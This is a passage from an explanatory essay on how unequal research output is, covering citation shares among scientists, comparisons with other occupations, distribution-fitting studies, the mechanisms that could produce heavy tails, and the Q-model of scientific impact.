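The right population depends on the question. If you want to know what becomes of everyone who tries research, you should include people who publish once and leave. But a funder choosing between working scientists should look at the narrower group, where the top tenth's share is typically between 50 and 70 percent.

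### What citations miss

Citations measure how much other researchers responded to a paper. Abramo and colleagues note that this response isn't necessarily a judgement that the work is good or even valid. They also cite several studies in which experts tended to rate better-cited papers higher, so citations do carry some information about quality. But the connection is loose, so people who rely on citations can still misidentify many of the most important papers.

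*Counting publications and citations* (2013) uses a simple model with invented numbers, in which 10 percent of papers have a high impact and 10 percent are highly cited, but only 3 percent are both. High-impact papers are then almost four times as likely as others to be highly cited. Even so, seven in ten highly cited papers have a low impact, and seven in ten high-impact papers aren't highly cited. Four papers with few citations would on average contain about as much high-impact work as one highly cited paper. The model shows that a citation ranking can be informative on average and still be wrong about many individual researchers.

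A researcher's citation total also depends heavily on a few papers. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that the most-cited tenth of a Nobel laureate's articles received 71 percent of the laureate's citations, on average across 15 laureates. For the network scientist Réka Albert, who is not a laureate, the figure was 92 percent. If citations overstate or understate the importance of one or two papers, the author's rank can change a lot.

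Research funding is another way to compare scientists, and it partly reflects the judgement of the experts who review applications. In most fields in Quebec, 11 to 18 percent of researchers received 80 percent of the money. In engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences, about 20 percent of researchers received that share. Overall, funding was more concentrated than papers but less concentrated than citations. But grants also reflect the cost of the work, so a large grant for expensive equipment doesn't mean the research matters more.

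Larivière and colleagues also checked whether the same researchers ranked highest on four measures: papers, citations, number of funded projects and amount of funding. About 20 percent of researchers were in the top tenth on at least one measure, but only 3.2 percent were in the top tenth on all four. About four in ten of the most-cited tenth were also in the best-funded tenth. Two measures can therefore be similarly unequal but have different researchers at the top.

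Lotka's count of outstanding contributions to physics relied more directly on expert judgement. Under his inverse-square law, the top tenth would have made roughly half of those contributions, which is about the share of ordinary papers that the top tenth produce in Poland.

The table compares these results with the 90/10 claim. The last column shows the top tenth's total divided by everyone else's.

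| Study | People and period | Measure | Top 10 percent's share | Top tenth compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 claim | Any field | Impact | 90% | 9 times |
| Kwiek and Roszka, earlier result | Polish scientists over three decades | Papers | About 50% | 1 time |
| Kwiek and Roszka, 2026 | 144,314 Polish scientists, 1992–2021 | Papers weighted by journal rank, full credit | A third to over half | 0.5 to just over 1 time |
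| Martin and colleagues | 235,533 *Physical Review* authors, 1893–2009 | Papers, divided credit | At most 80% | At most 4 times |
| Nielsen and Andersen | 4 million authors, 2015 | Citations | 57% (estimate) | 1.3 times |
| Kladakis and colleagues | 27,664 British physicists, 1980–2018 | Citations per year, full credit | 72% (estimate) | 2.5 times |
| Frahm and Shepelyansky | Scientists with 500 or more citations at eight universities, 2026 | Citations above 500, full credit | 52.5–68.8% | 1.1 to 2.2 times |
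| Frahm and Shepelyansky | Everyone at Princeton with a citation, 2026 | Citations, full credit | 83% (estimate) | 5 times |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 15 million author identifiers, 1996–2011 | Citations, full credit | 86% (estimate) | 6 times |
| Larivière and colleagues | All humanities researchers in Quebec, 2000–2007 | Citations of journal articles, full credit | At least 87% | At least 7 times |

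## How unequal is output in other occupations?

In ordinary jobs such as cooking or delivering mail, the top 10 percent of workers produce around 13 to 16 percent of the output. The top 10 percent of startups probably account for about 90 percent of the value of all startups. Research lies between the two, since the most-cited 10 percent of scientists usually receive 50 to 70 percent of the citations.

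### From mail carriers to startups

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, the full review that the 80,000 Hours article summarises, Daniel and Todd gathered top shares for many occupations. The most extreme case was Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. In 2014 data, the top 0.5 percent of its companies accounted for more than two thirds of their combined market value, and the top 1 percent for more than four fifths. In a power law where the top 1 percent hold 80 percent of the total, the top 10 percent hold 89 percent, so these companies come close to a 90/10 split.

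For simple jobs, Daniel and Todd report that the top 1 percent of workers produce 3 to 3.7 percent of the output. They got these figures by fitting bell curves to data from a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch. Both figures seem twice as high as they should be. According to the same review, a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook, and one at the 99.99th percentile only 2.2 times as much. The top 1 percent of cooks therefore can't produce 3.7 times the average, as they would have to if they produced 3.7 percent of the output.

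We can calculate the correct figures by assuming that output follows a bell curve. The top 1 percent of workers are then on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 10 percent are on average 1.75. The standard deviation of output is 19 percent of the mean in jobs like mail carrier and 32 percent in jobs like cook. The top 1 percent therefore produce 1.5 to 1.8 percent of the output, and the top 10 percent produce 13 to 16 percent.

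Daniel and Todd warn readers to check their numbers before relying on them heavily. This error affects one of their conclusions, that the 3.7 percent for cooks is close to the 4.0 percent of papers that the top 1 percent of scientists with long careers write. With the correct figure for cooks, the scientists' share is about twice the cooks'.

| Group | Measure | Top 10 percent's share |
|---|---|---|
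| Mail carriers and similar workers | Output | 13% (corrected) |
| Cooks and similar workers | Output | 16% (corrected) |
| Physicians, attorneys and similar workers | Output | 18–20% (estimate) |
| Top 200 US film directors | Box office takings | 27% |
| Scientists in most large studies | Papers | About 50% |
| Scientists in most large studies | Citations | 50–70% |
| Novelists with at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list | Weeks on the list | 68% |
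| Y Combinator companies, 2014 | Market value | About 90% (estimate) |

The estimate for physicians and attorneys assumes either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution with the spread that the meta-analysis found.

Some of the sources behind the review are weak. The figures for novelists come from a 2018 blog post by Michael Tauberg and leave out every author who spent less than six weeks on the list. They also exactly match a power law with an alpha of 1.2, so they seem to come from a fitted curve rather than a direct count. The same curve produces the review's claim that the top 1 percent of these authors stay on the list more than 25 times longer than the median author.

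As in science, the measured inequality depends heavily on the choice of group. The top fifth of directors of major American films earned 80 percent of the box office takings between 1970 and 2018. Among the top 200 directors, the top fifth earned only 40 percent.

The top tenth of people by income receive 22 percent of all income in Sweden, 30 percent in the United States and 51 percent in South Africa. Worldwide, the share is 60 percent, partly because average incomes differ so much between countries. Income is a poor measure of what people produce because it also depends on where they live and what they own.

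The evidence on software is the thinnest. Daniel and Todd cite one 1994 paper on programmers' output but give no top share. They support the popular claim that the best programmers produce ten times as much as the average one by referring to a Google search, an unsourced Netflix presentation and a Google executive who put the difference at 300 times. Even if the tenfold figure is right, "the best" must mean far fewer than a tenth of programmers, because a top tenth that averaged ten times the mean would produce all the output.

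### Does job performance follow a power law?

Organisational psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. Some advised removing employees with unusually high sales from the data before analysing it. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the bell-curve assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 people.

Most of those people were researchers. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the papers that 490,185 authors published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. They also counted award nominations and similar honours for 17,750 entertainers, and election wins or years in office for 42,745 politicians. The other 60 samples covered athletes.

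For each sample, they fitted a bell curve and a Pareto distribution and used a chi-square statistic to measure how far each was from the data. The Pareto fit better in all 54 research fields, all 42 samples of entertainers and 31 of the 42 samples of politicians. The bell curve predicted far too few people at the top. Of 3,313 Grammy nominees, for example, it predicted that about five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

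This is strong evidence against a bell curve but weak evidence for a power law. A bell curve was never plausible for counts of papers. In agriculture, the average author had 1.91 papers with a standard deviation of 2.54, and a bell curve with those values would give more than a fifth of authors a negative number of papers. The Pareto fit far better than the bell curve but still fit badly. Its average chi-square in the research fields was 23,888, compared with 44 trillion for the bell curve, while a curve that fit the data would have a value close to the number of categories in the comparison.

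*Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (Spain, Credé and colleagues, 2017) similarly objected that the conclusion doesn't follow unless a power law fits better than a plausible alternative such as the lognormal. The blog post *normal density is not fractal* (2012) accepted that performance is skewed but doubted that the Pareto was the right curve. It also pointed out that the right-hand side of a bell curve looks somewhat like a Pareto, so a profession that admits only people from the top of a bell curve could look skewed even if talent in the whole population isn't. But this effect is fairly small. If a profession admitted everyone above the average, and output were proportional to their distance above it, the top tenth of its members would produce only 26 percent of the output.

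Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, thought the extreme skew might come from the choice of measures. They proposed seven criteria for a fair measure of performance, the first being that it should reflect what workers do. O'Boyle and Aguinis, for example, used basketball players' career points, which depend on how long someone plays. When Beck and colleagues used points per minute on court instead, they found no heavy tail.

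Managers' ratings also tend to look more equal than workers' results. Chambers (2016) found that ratings fit a bell curve, while objective measures fit an exponential distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis had left ratings out because employers often tell managers to spread them along a bell curve.

Beck and colleagues accepted that the results in the 2012 study were far from a bell curve, but didn't regard those results as job performance. The 90/10 claim is about impact, which is a result, so those skewed measures are more relevant to it.

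*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) made the kind of comparison that Spain and colleagues wanted. It used 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. These included most of the earlier data, along with samples of workers such as bank tellers and grocery checkers. For each sample, the study compared seven distributions in pairs, using the method of Clauset and colleagues, and rejected any that fit significantly worse than another. If more than one remained, two further rules favoured the simpler distribution.

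| Best distribution | Samples | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 113 | 49% |
| Exponential | 58 | 25% |
| Lognormal | 13 | 6% |
| Bell curve | 11 | 5% |
| Weibull | 8 | 3% |
| Pure power law | 5 | 2% |
| Undecided | 21 | 9% |

A power law with an exponential cutoff resembles an ordinary power law, except that very large values are much rarer. Aguinis, who co-wrote the 2012 paper and was one of the original proponents of power laws, now found a pure one in only 2 percent of samples. Similarly, *Generic temporal features of performance rankings in sports and games* reports that Zipf's law, the version of a power law for rankings, didn't accurately fit any of the sports or games it covered.

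It is less certain that the lognormal fits poorly. One of the tie-breaking rules favors distributions that can take fewer shapes, so the method chose the exponential whenever the data couldn't distinguish it from a lognormal. Joo and colleagues defend the rule with a simulation in which their method identified the true distribution 91 percent of the time with the rule and 58 percent without it.

These results make 90/10 splits less likely in most occupations. Under an exponential distribution, the top tenth produce at most 33 percent of the output. Under a power law with a cutoff, they can produce more, but less than under the same power law without the cutoff.

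### Fighter aces, grant winners and Olympians

The shape of the distribution may also depend on the rules of a competition. In 2026, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, tested this with five groups:

- 1,148 German fighter aces from the Second World War, by number of aerial victories
- 524 American biologists and 1,323 computer scientists, by number of federal research grants
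- 446 American Olympic swimmers and 137 French Olympic fencers, by medals

They fitted three distributions to the upper part of each group. A power law would suggest that early winners went on to dominate. A geometric distribution, which has a much thinner tail, would suggest that past success gave people little advantage. They expected a lognormal, which lies between the two, in groups where competition was demanding but people had many chances to use their skill.

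The lognormal fit best in all five groups. When Zhukov and colleagues split the groups by period, it still fit best in nine of the 13 periods with enough data. A power law fit best for pilots who started in 1940, when well-trained Germans faced less prepared opponents. It also fit best for American swimmers from 1980 to 2016, the era of Michael Phelps, and for French fencers in the same years. The geometric distribution fit best only for biologists who received their first grant between 1996 and 2000, when the budget of the National Institutes of Health was doubling and grants were easier to get.

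These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The lognormal also passed the test of fit in all four exceptional periods, so the data don't clearly show that the shape changed. The method also favours the lognormal, because it compares the three distributions on the largest part of the data that a lognormal can fit.

None of the five groups looks close to 90/10. If output in each group followed a lognormal distribution with the same average and spread, the top tenth would have about 36 percent of the aces' victories, 34 percent of the biologists' grants, 27 percent of the computer scientists' grants and 33 percent of the swimmers' medal total. But each group includes only people who had already succeeded several times, so the top tenth's share among everyone who competed would be higher.

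### What do the unequal occupations have in common?

Daniel and Todd expect the largest differences in complex work that is also "scaleable", meaning that its results can vary by many orders of magnitude. A novel or a song can reach millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, while a cook has to make every meal separately.

Some measures also have a ceiling. IMDb rates films from 1 to 10, so no film can score more than ten times as high as another, but box office takings have no such limit. In *Cumulative Advantage*, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) show the same effect in data on 219 call centre employees. Calls per hour roughly follow a bell curve, because each call takes time. Revenue per hour is much more unequal, because a $1,000 sale may take no longer than a $100 sale.

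Aguinis and colleagues checked which features of a job go with unequal output, using the same 229 samples that Joo and colleagues later used. A power law was more likely in jobs with these features:

- Past success makes further output cheaper. A travel agent with regular customers, for example, can make more bookings with less effort.
- A few people can take resources or opportunities from the others, as when a star player gets most of the playing time.
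- Workers have more freedom to decide how to do the job.
- The work is more complex.
- Output has a high ceiling or none.

All of these except complexity were also associated with a larger proportion of star performers. The study compares existing occupations, so it can't show that giving workers more freedom, for example, would make their output more unequal.

Research has most of these features. Scientists have a lot of freedom, their work is complex, and any number of people can use a published result. Citations are like the call centre's revenue, because one more citation takes the author almost no extra work. Papers are more like calls, since each takes time to write. This may partly explain why citations are more unequal than papers.

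### Do sales and valuations measure people or markets?

A reader of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a novelist who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than another isn't 25 times more talented. The author and the marketing team may be only slightly better, but the winner takes most of the sales. The reader said that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, while a local landscaping company doesn't need the best landscaper in the world. The reader added that citations work like textbook sales.

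Daniel and Todd agreed that differences in talent aren't the only explanation for differences in results. But they replied that heavy tails can also arise without winner-take-most markets, through luck or through factors that multiply together, such as intelligence and effort.

Multiplying factors together doesn't by itself produce a split close to 90/10, though, unless there are many factors or they vary a great deal. If output were the product of two independent factors that each varied as much as cooks' output does, the top tenth of workers would produce less than 20 percent of the total.

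*Team Performance* (Bradley and Aguinis, 2022) examined 274 distributions covering 200,825 teams in areas such as sport, firefighting and customer service. Only 11 percent of the distributions followed a bell curve, and heavy tails were common whether or not the teams competed in tournaments. Results can therefore be unequal without winner-take-all competition, although such competition may explain the most extreme cases, such as startups.

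Another reader asked what the objection means for research funding. If the best candidate's work would get 1,000 more citations than the next person's, a funder shouldn't necessarily pay much more for it, because the second candidate's work might be almost as good. The difference in citations would be a better guide to what the funder gains by choosing the best candidate if that candidate could solve a problem that the other couldn't.

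## Why is research output so unequal?

A scientist with a hundred times as many citations as another may be far more able, or may have had an early grant, a larger laboratory or good luck. At least five mechanisms can make output heavy-tailed, and they imply very different things about how much people differ. Several probably operate at once, and most turn small differences between people into much larger differences in results.

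### Abilities that multiply

In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, studied how many papers researchers wrote at Bell Laboratories and at national laboratories such as Los Alamos. The counts were roughly lognormal. To explain them, he suggested that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, which *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, lists:

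1. Find a good problem.
2. Make progress on it.
3. Recognise a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write it up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Learn from criticism.
7. Find the determination to submit the paper.
8. Make the changes that the journal asks for.

If a person has a separate chance of clearing each of the eight hurdles, their rate of publishing is proportional to the product of those chances. Someone who is 50 percent more likely than a colleague to clear each hurdle publishes about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Someone who has almost no chance of clearing one hurdle publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

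If the odds are literally probabilities, a 50 percent advantage can't produce a gap much larger than 26. No probability can exceed 1, so the colleague must clear each hurdle at most two times in three and would publish at most about 4 percent of the projects they start. The gap can be larger if some of the steps have no upper limit, such as the number of good problems a person thinks of in a year.

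How unequal a field's output is depends on how much researchers vary at each step. Suppose someone one standard deviation above the median at a step is 50 percent better at it than the median researcher. If the eight abilities are unrelated, sigma is 1.15 and the top tenth of researchers write 45 percent of the papers, close to the share in most studies. About one researcher in 430 is at least 26 times as productive as the median. If people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two abilities, sigma rises to 2.43 and the top tenth write 88 percent of the papers.

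Multiplying abilities produces much less inequality when people differ less in each one. If eight unrelated abilities each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the mean, the top tenth produce only about 16 percent of the output, the same as for cooks. If the standard deviation is 20 percent of the mean, their share is about 23 percent. Shockley's argument therefore works only if people differ a lot at each step or the same people tend to be good at every step.

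Readers of the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* pointed out that a researcher who writes badly can collaborate with someone who writes well, so being weak at one step need not ruin a career.

The economist Michael Kremer applied similar arithmetic to teams in 1993. He called his model the O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each worker does one task, and a single failure can ruin the whole product. If a project has eight tasks, a team whose members each succeed 95 percent of the time completes 66 percent of its projects. A team whose members each succeed 80 percent of the time completes 17 percent, about a quarter as many.

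If we mix the two groups so that each team has four members of each kind, both teams complete 33 percent of their projects. Employers therefore have a reason to keep the best workers together, because this produces more in total (66 + 17 against 33 + 33). A worker's record also depends on their colleagues. Someone with a 95 percent success rate completes twice as many projects in the strong team as in a mixed one.

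### Success that leads to more success

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work, and attract more money and better students. He called this the Matthew effect, after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. It is also known as cumulative advantage.

Derek de Solla Price, who proposed the square-root law of papers, later built a simple model of how cumulative advantage affects citations:

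1. Papers appear one at a time, and each cites the same number of earlier papers, m.
2. An earlier paper's chance of getting each citation is proportional to the citations it already has, plus one. Without the extra one, a new paper could never get its first citation.
3. As the process continues, citations approach a power law. The share of papers with exactly k citations falls as k to the power of −(2 + 1/m). The share with more than k citations, which is what alpha describes, falls as k to the power of −(1 + 1/m).

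All papers in this model are equally good, but cumulative advantage can still produce a 90/10 split in citations. If each paper cites one earlier paper, two thirds of all papers have no citations and the most-cited tenth receive 70 percent of the total. If each cites ten earlier papers, the most-cited tenth receive about 91 percent in a very large field.

The most-cited papers in Price's model are mostly the oldest. When each paper cites one other, the oldest tenth receive 53 percent of the citations. Citations are spread much more equally among papers of the same age. Once those papers have many citations each, the most-cited tenth have only about a third of the group's total. If papers of the same age are much more unequal than that in a real field, something outside the model, such as differences in quality, must also contribute.

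Frota and colleagues studied Brazilian fellowship holders and found that inequality in the number of papers published by researchers of similar career age rises steadily as careers advance. This wouldn't happen if each person kept publishing at their own constant rate, so the result fits cumulative advantage. But it could also arise because senior researchers lead groups of very different sizes, or because people's abilities grow further apart with experience.

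A better test compares people who were almost identical until one of them had a success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) did this with recent PhDs who had applied for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. The funder ranked the applicants and applied a strict cutoff, so those just above it were probably no better than those just below.

Of the applicants who narrowly won the first grant, worth €250,000, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly missed it. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. That gap was 40 percent of the difference in later funding between the best- and worst-ranked applicants. The narrow winners were also more likely to become full professors (28 percent against 19 percent).

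Part of the difference arose because fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40 percent compared with 59 percent of the winners. Winners who applied also succeeded more often, at a rate of about 44 percent compared with 25 percent for losers who applied.

Bol and colleagues found that researchers just above the funding line did not go on to have more publications, more citations or higher h-indices than those just below it. So the grant created a large inequality in money and careers, but apparently not in output.

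Early grants may also have a much smaller effect on later funding elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 percent of those who won early funding received later funding, compared with 18 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all applicants, the figures were 26 and 15 percent, so most of the overall gap probably reflects differences between applicants that existed before the first grant.

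Traag and colleagues found a clearer effect on whether people applied again. They estimated that an average applicant had a 36 percent chance of reapplying within five years after a success and a 29 percent chance after a failure. Reviewers didn't give earlier winners higher scores. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic research with AI agents, every applicant near the funding line reapplied, and narrow winners gained no detectable funding advantage. We would expect this if discouragement causes most of the effect, although the simulation was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

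*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that narrowly missing a grant from the US National Institutes of Health raised a scientist's average citations per paper by 34 percent. Traag and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who applied again, but not among all applicants. They suspect that unsuccessful applicants tend to reapply only if their work is doing well, which would make those who reapply look better than the winners.

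*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared winners with unsuccessful applicants among 814 people who applied for medical research awards in Britain, adjusting for age, earlier publications and other differences. Winners later received more research income, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. Among women, however, winners did get more citations. Interviews suggest this may be because the awards gave women protected time, which they valued; 14 of the 24 female award holders took maternity leave during the award.

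Researchers can use prizes to separate the effects of reputation and resources, because a prize can't improve a paper that its winner has already published. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment in the United States. It matched the winners' earlier papers with very similar papers by scientists who had come close to winning.

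The winners' papers got extra citations after the announcement, but the effect was small and soon faded. It was larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality, for example because it was in a little-known journal or a new area of research. When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of each paper, the effect looked much larger. Studies that don't control for the quality of each paper may therefore exaggerate how much reputation matters.

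The Music Lab experiment shows a much stronger effect outside science. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without seeing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest into eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song.

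Downloads were more unequal when people could see the counts, and each world had different hits. One song ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. If citations work in a similar way, a large citation gap between two middling papers may mean little, while one between an excellent paper and a poor one is more informative. But scientists usually have more expertise and more at stake than people choosing free songs, so they may copy each other less.

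### Unequal working conditions

Suppose two equally able professors run laboratories in which every member, including the professor, produces one paper a year. If each professor's name goes on every paper from their own laboratory, a professor with two assistants has three papers a year and one with eleven has twelve. The second professor appears four times as productive, although the output per person is the same.

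Larger research groups seem to explain much of the productivity advantage of elite American universities. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) used data on 78,802 faculty members at 262 universities. Those at more prestigious universities had more funded graduate students and postdocs, led larger groups and published more. But the number of papers they wrote without group members didn't increase much with prestige, and neither did the productivity of the group members themselves. The pattern was strongest in disciplines where researchers normally work in groups.

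To separate the effect of the place from that of the person, Zhang and colleagues also looked at 778 faculty members who had moved. According to *Young Male and Female Scientists*, they paired similar researchers, one of whom moved somewhere with more available labour and the other somewhere with less. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019) used matched pairs in a single field and also concluded that the place where people work drives their productivity and prominence. Such comparisons are better than simply comparing universities, but they can't rule out that elite universities recruit people whose careers are about to take off.

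A researcher's environment may matter more for highly cited papers than for the number of papers. In *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026), American faculty who had trained abroad published 1.13 more papers a year than their colleagues, and 0.89 more than colleagues at the same institution and rank, in the same field and year. They also published 0.09 more papers a year among the most-cited 1 percent, but that lead almost disappeared in the second comparison. Either a good position helps people write highly cited papers, or the institutions that offer such positions choose people who already write them.

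Even fair selection can turn modest differences into large ones. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* reports that 20.4 percent of universities trained 80 percent of American faculty with US doctorates. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows that a high enough hiring threshold can produce this kind of imbalance even if hiring is fair and these universities' graduates are only modestly better.

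Suppose the productivity of graduates from two universities follows bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If only people at least 2.5 standard deviations above the weaker university's average get faculty jobs, 0.6 percent of its graduates get one, compared with 2.3 percent from the stronger university, a rate 3.7 times as high. Those who get jobs also get laboratories and students, so the gap in later output may be even larger.

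European evidence suggests that institutions matter less. *The European research elite* (2025) studied highly productive academics in 11 countries and found that institutional factors were poor predictors of who was highly productive. It suggests that some people have a "sacred spark", an inner drive to do research wherever they work. *The impact of unproductive and top researchers on overall university research performance* (2018) found that top professors in Italy are spread fairly evenly between universities. Differences between universities therefore can't explain much of the inequality between researchers there, though differences between groups within a university still could.

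More resources also bring diminishing returns. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that the impact of Canadian researchers was only weakly related to their funding, and generally rose more slowly than the funding did. If output grew with the square root of funding, for example, someone with 100 times as much money would produce only ten times as much. Unequal funding would then make output unequal, but less unequal than the funding.

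### Markets that reward the best

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in income. This requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that several weaker performers can't replace a better one. For example, attending many concerts by mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing one by a great singer.

Suppose one researcher can raise a product's revenue by 1 percent and another by 1.1 percent, and the company can hire only one of them. If the product earns $10 million a year, the better researcher is worth $10,000 a year more. If it earns $10 billion, the difference is $10 million, although the gap in their ability is the same.

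Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies this reasoning to the pay of leading AI researchers. It roughly estimates that a postdoc earns about $50,000 a year and a superstar at a leading AI company earns more than $30 million, at least 600 times as much. Superstars also earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

Both of Rosen's conditions seem to hold. A few AI models serve an enormous number of users, so one improvement can reach all of them. Companies also have limited computing power, so they can't simply hire more people and let each run their own experiments. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all get their insights from the same two experiments.

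Pay is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers differ. Epoch AI adds that top researchers may know valuable trade secrets or manage large teams, and that companies may pay more because they believe they are in a race. But it knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, so it can't tell how much of the pay gap is due to ability.

Pay can also understate differences in output. Shockley noticed that the best-paid researchers of his time earned only 50 to 100 percent more than their peers, even though some published many times as much. He thought laboratories could gain by hiring the most productive people and paying them more.

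Citations can exaggerate how much researchers differ, because a method that is only slightly better than its rivals may get nearly all the citations, just as a slightly better textbook may get nearly all the sales.

### Luck among equals

Luck alone can also make the output of equally able researchers very unequal, but only some kinds of luck can. If every researcher can expect to write ten papers over some period, and chance determines each paper independently, the top tenth write only about 16 percent of the total, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

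Occasional very large successes matter more. Suppose every paper's citations come from the same lognormal distribution, with a sigma of 1.5, no matter who wrote it. If every researcher writes one paper, the top tenth of researchers get 59 percent of the citations. If everyone writes twenty, the top tenth get roughly a quarter, because most people have had a few good papers by then.

Luck makes output most unequal when its effects carry over from year to year and multiply. Imagine that all researchers start with the same output and each tosses a coin once a year. Heads stands for good luck, such as gaining a good collaborator, and multiplies their yearly output by 1.5. Tails stands for bad luck, such as losing one, and divides it by 1.5. After ten years, the top tenth produce nearly half of that year's output. After forty years, the top tenth produce nearly 90 percent, even though all the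 researchers are equally able.

Real careers are probably less random than this. How much luck determines who succeeds depends largely on whether the same people keep succeeding, and we can't learn that from coin tosses.

### How could we tell the mechanisms apart?

We can't infer from the shape of the distribution which mechanism produced it. A lognormal in which the top tenth of researchers produce half the output could come from eight unrelated abilities that multiply together, if someone one standard deviation above the middle is 57 percent better at each. It could also come from about ten years of coin tosses with compounding effects among equally able researchers. A power law doesn't identify the mechanism either. Price's model produces one among identical papers through cumulative advantage, but a power law in ability would produce one without it.

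To separate the mechanisms, we need to know what happens when people's circumstances change, or whether the same people succeed again.

| Mechanism | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Multiplied abilities | Separate measures of people's skill at each step, multiplied together, predict their later output, even after they move |
| Cumulative advantage | A grant or prize awarded almost at random leads to a growing gap in later success |
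| Unequal conditions | Output rises when someone gets more staff or equipment, and falls when they lose it |
| Superstar markets | A small improvement in quality brings a large increase in reward, and losing the best person costs the field little because the next best is nearly as good |
| Luck | Equally able people end up far apart, and the winners change if the process starts again |

Researchers can rarely restart a field, as they could the Music Lab, but they can study what happens to a field when one of its leading scientists dies unexpectedly.

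The Dutch grants changed people's funding but had no detectable effect on their publications, so cumulative advantage could be strong in careers and weak in research output. We also learn little about the very best applicants by comparing those near the funding cutoff, because the best would have won anyway, and they matter most to the top share.

The mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A small advantage in ability may get someone a job at a leading university. A larger group there helps them write more papers, and those papers help them win grants. Even a perfect experiment on group size would partly measure the effect of ability, because the most able people may make the best use of a large group.

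## Can the most productive researchers be identified in advance?

A funder needs to know whether the researchers who produce far more than others will do so again, but not why they do. If 10 out of 100 researchers produce 90 percent of the impact, a funder with perfect foresight can pick those ten and get the full 90 percent. If success is random, it can expect only 10 percent from any ten it picks.

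80,000 Hours warns that even a trait that does predict output may not help much in identifying the top performers. If output is intelligence plus luck, and luck is heavy-tailed, most of the biggest successes will come from luck, and people's expected output will differ much less than their results. But it also thinks the clearest evidence that output is very unequal and partly predictable comes from science.

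### The Q-model

The best-known attempt to separate ability from luck is the Q-model. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

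Such randomness might suggest that every paper is a draw from the same lottery, and that physicists differ only in how many tickets they buy. Sinatra and colleagues tried this model first, and it failed. Physicists whose other papers were well cited also had better-cited best papers, which pure chance didn't explain. They therefore gave each physicist a constant factor, Q:

impact of a paper = Q × p

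Here p represents luck and is drawn separately for each paper from the same distribution for every researcher. A paper with a p of 10 gets 20 citations if its author has a Q of 2, and 50 if its author has a Q of 5.

To estimate Q, you average the logarithms of a person's citation counts, subtract the field's average for log p, and undo the logarithm. One highly cited paper therefore changes Q very little. If someone had 20 papers with 10 citations each, raising one paper to 1,000 citations would make their total about six times as high but increase their Q by only 26 percent. A high Q requires many well-cited papers. Three physicists in the study had about 100 papers each, but their Qs were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

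Q also seems stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of each physicist's papers, for 823 physicists. For 95 percent of the physicists, the two estimates differed no more than they would have if the papers had come in random order.

The model predicts that writing more papers helps high-Q scientists much more than others. With 100 papers, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 can expect their best paper to get about 30 citations, and one with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Another 100 papers would raise that expected count by only seven for the first scientist, but by more than 50 for the second.

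Sinatra and colleagues then used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their later h-index. For 71 percent of scientists, the true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, the figure would have been about 95 percent, so the forecasts are informative but their error ranges are too narrow. Q was also better at picking out Nobel laureates than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers, with the number of papers doing worst.

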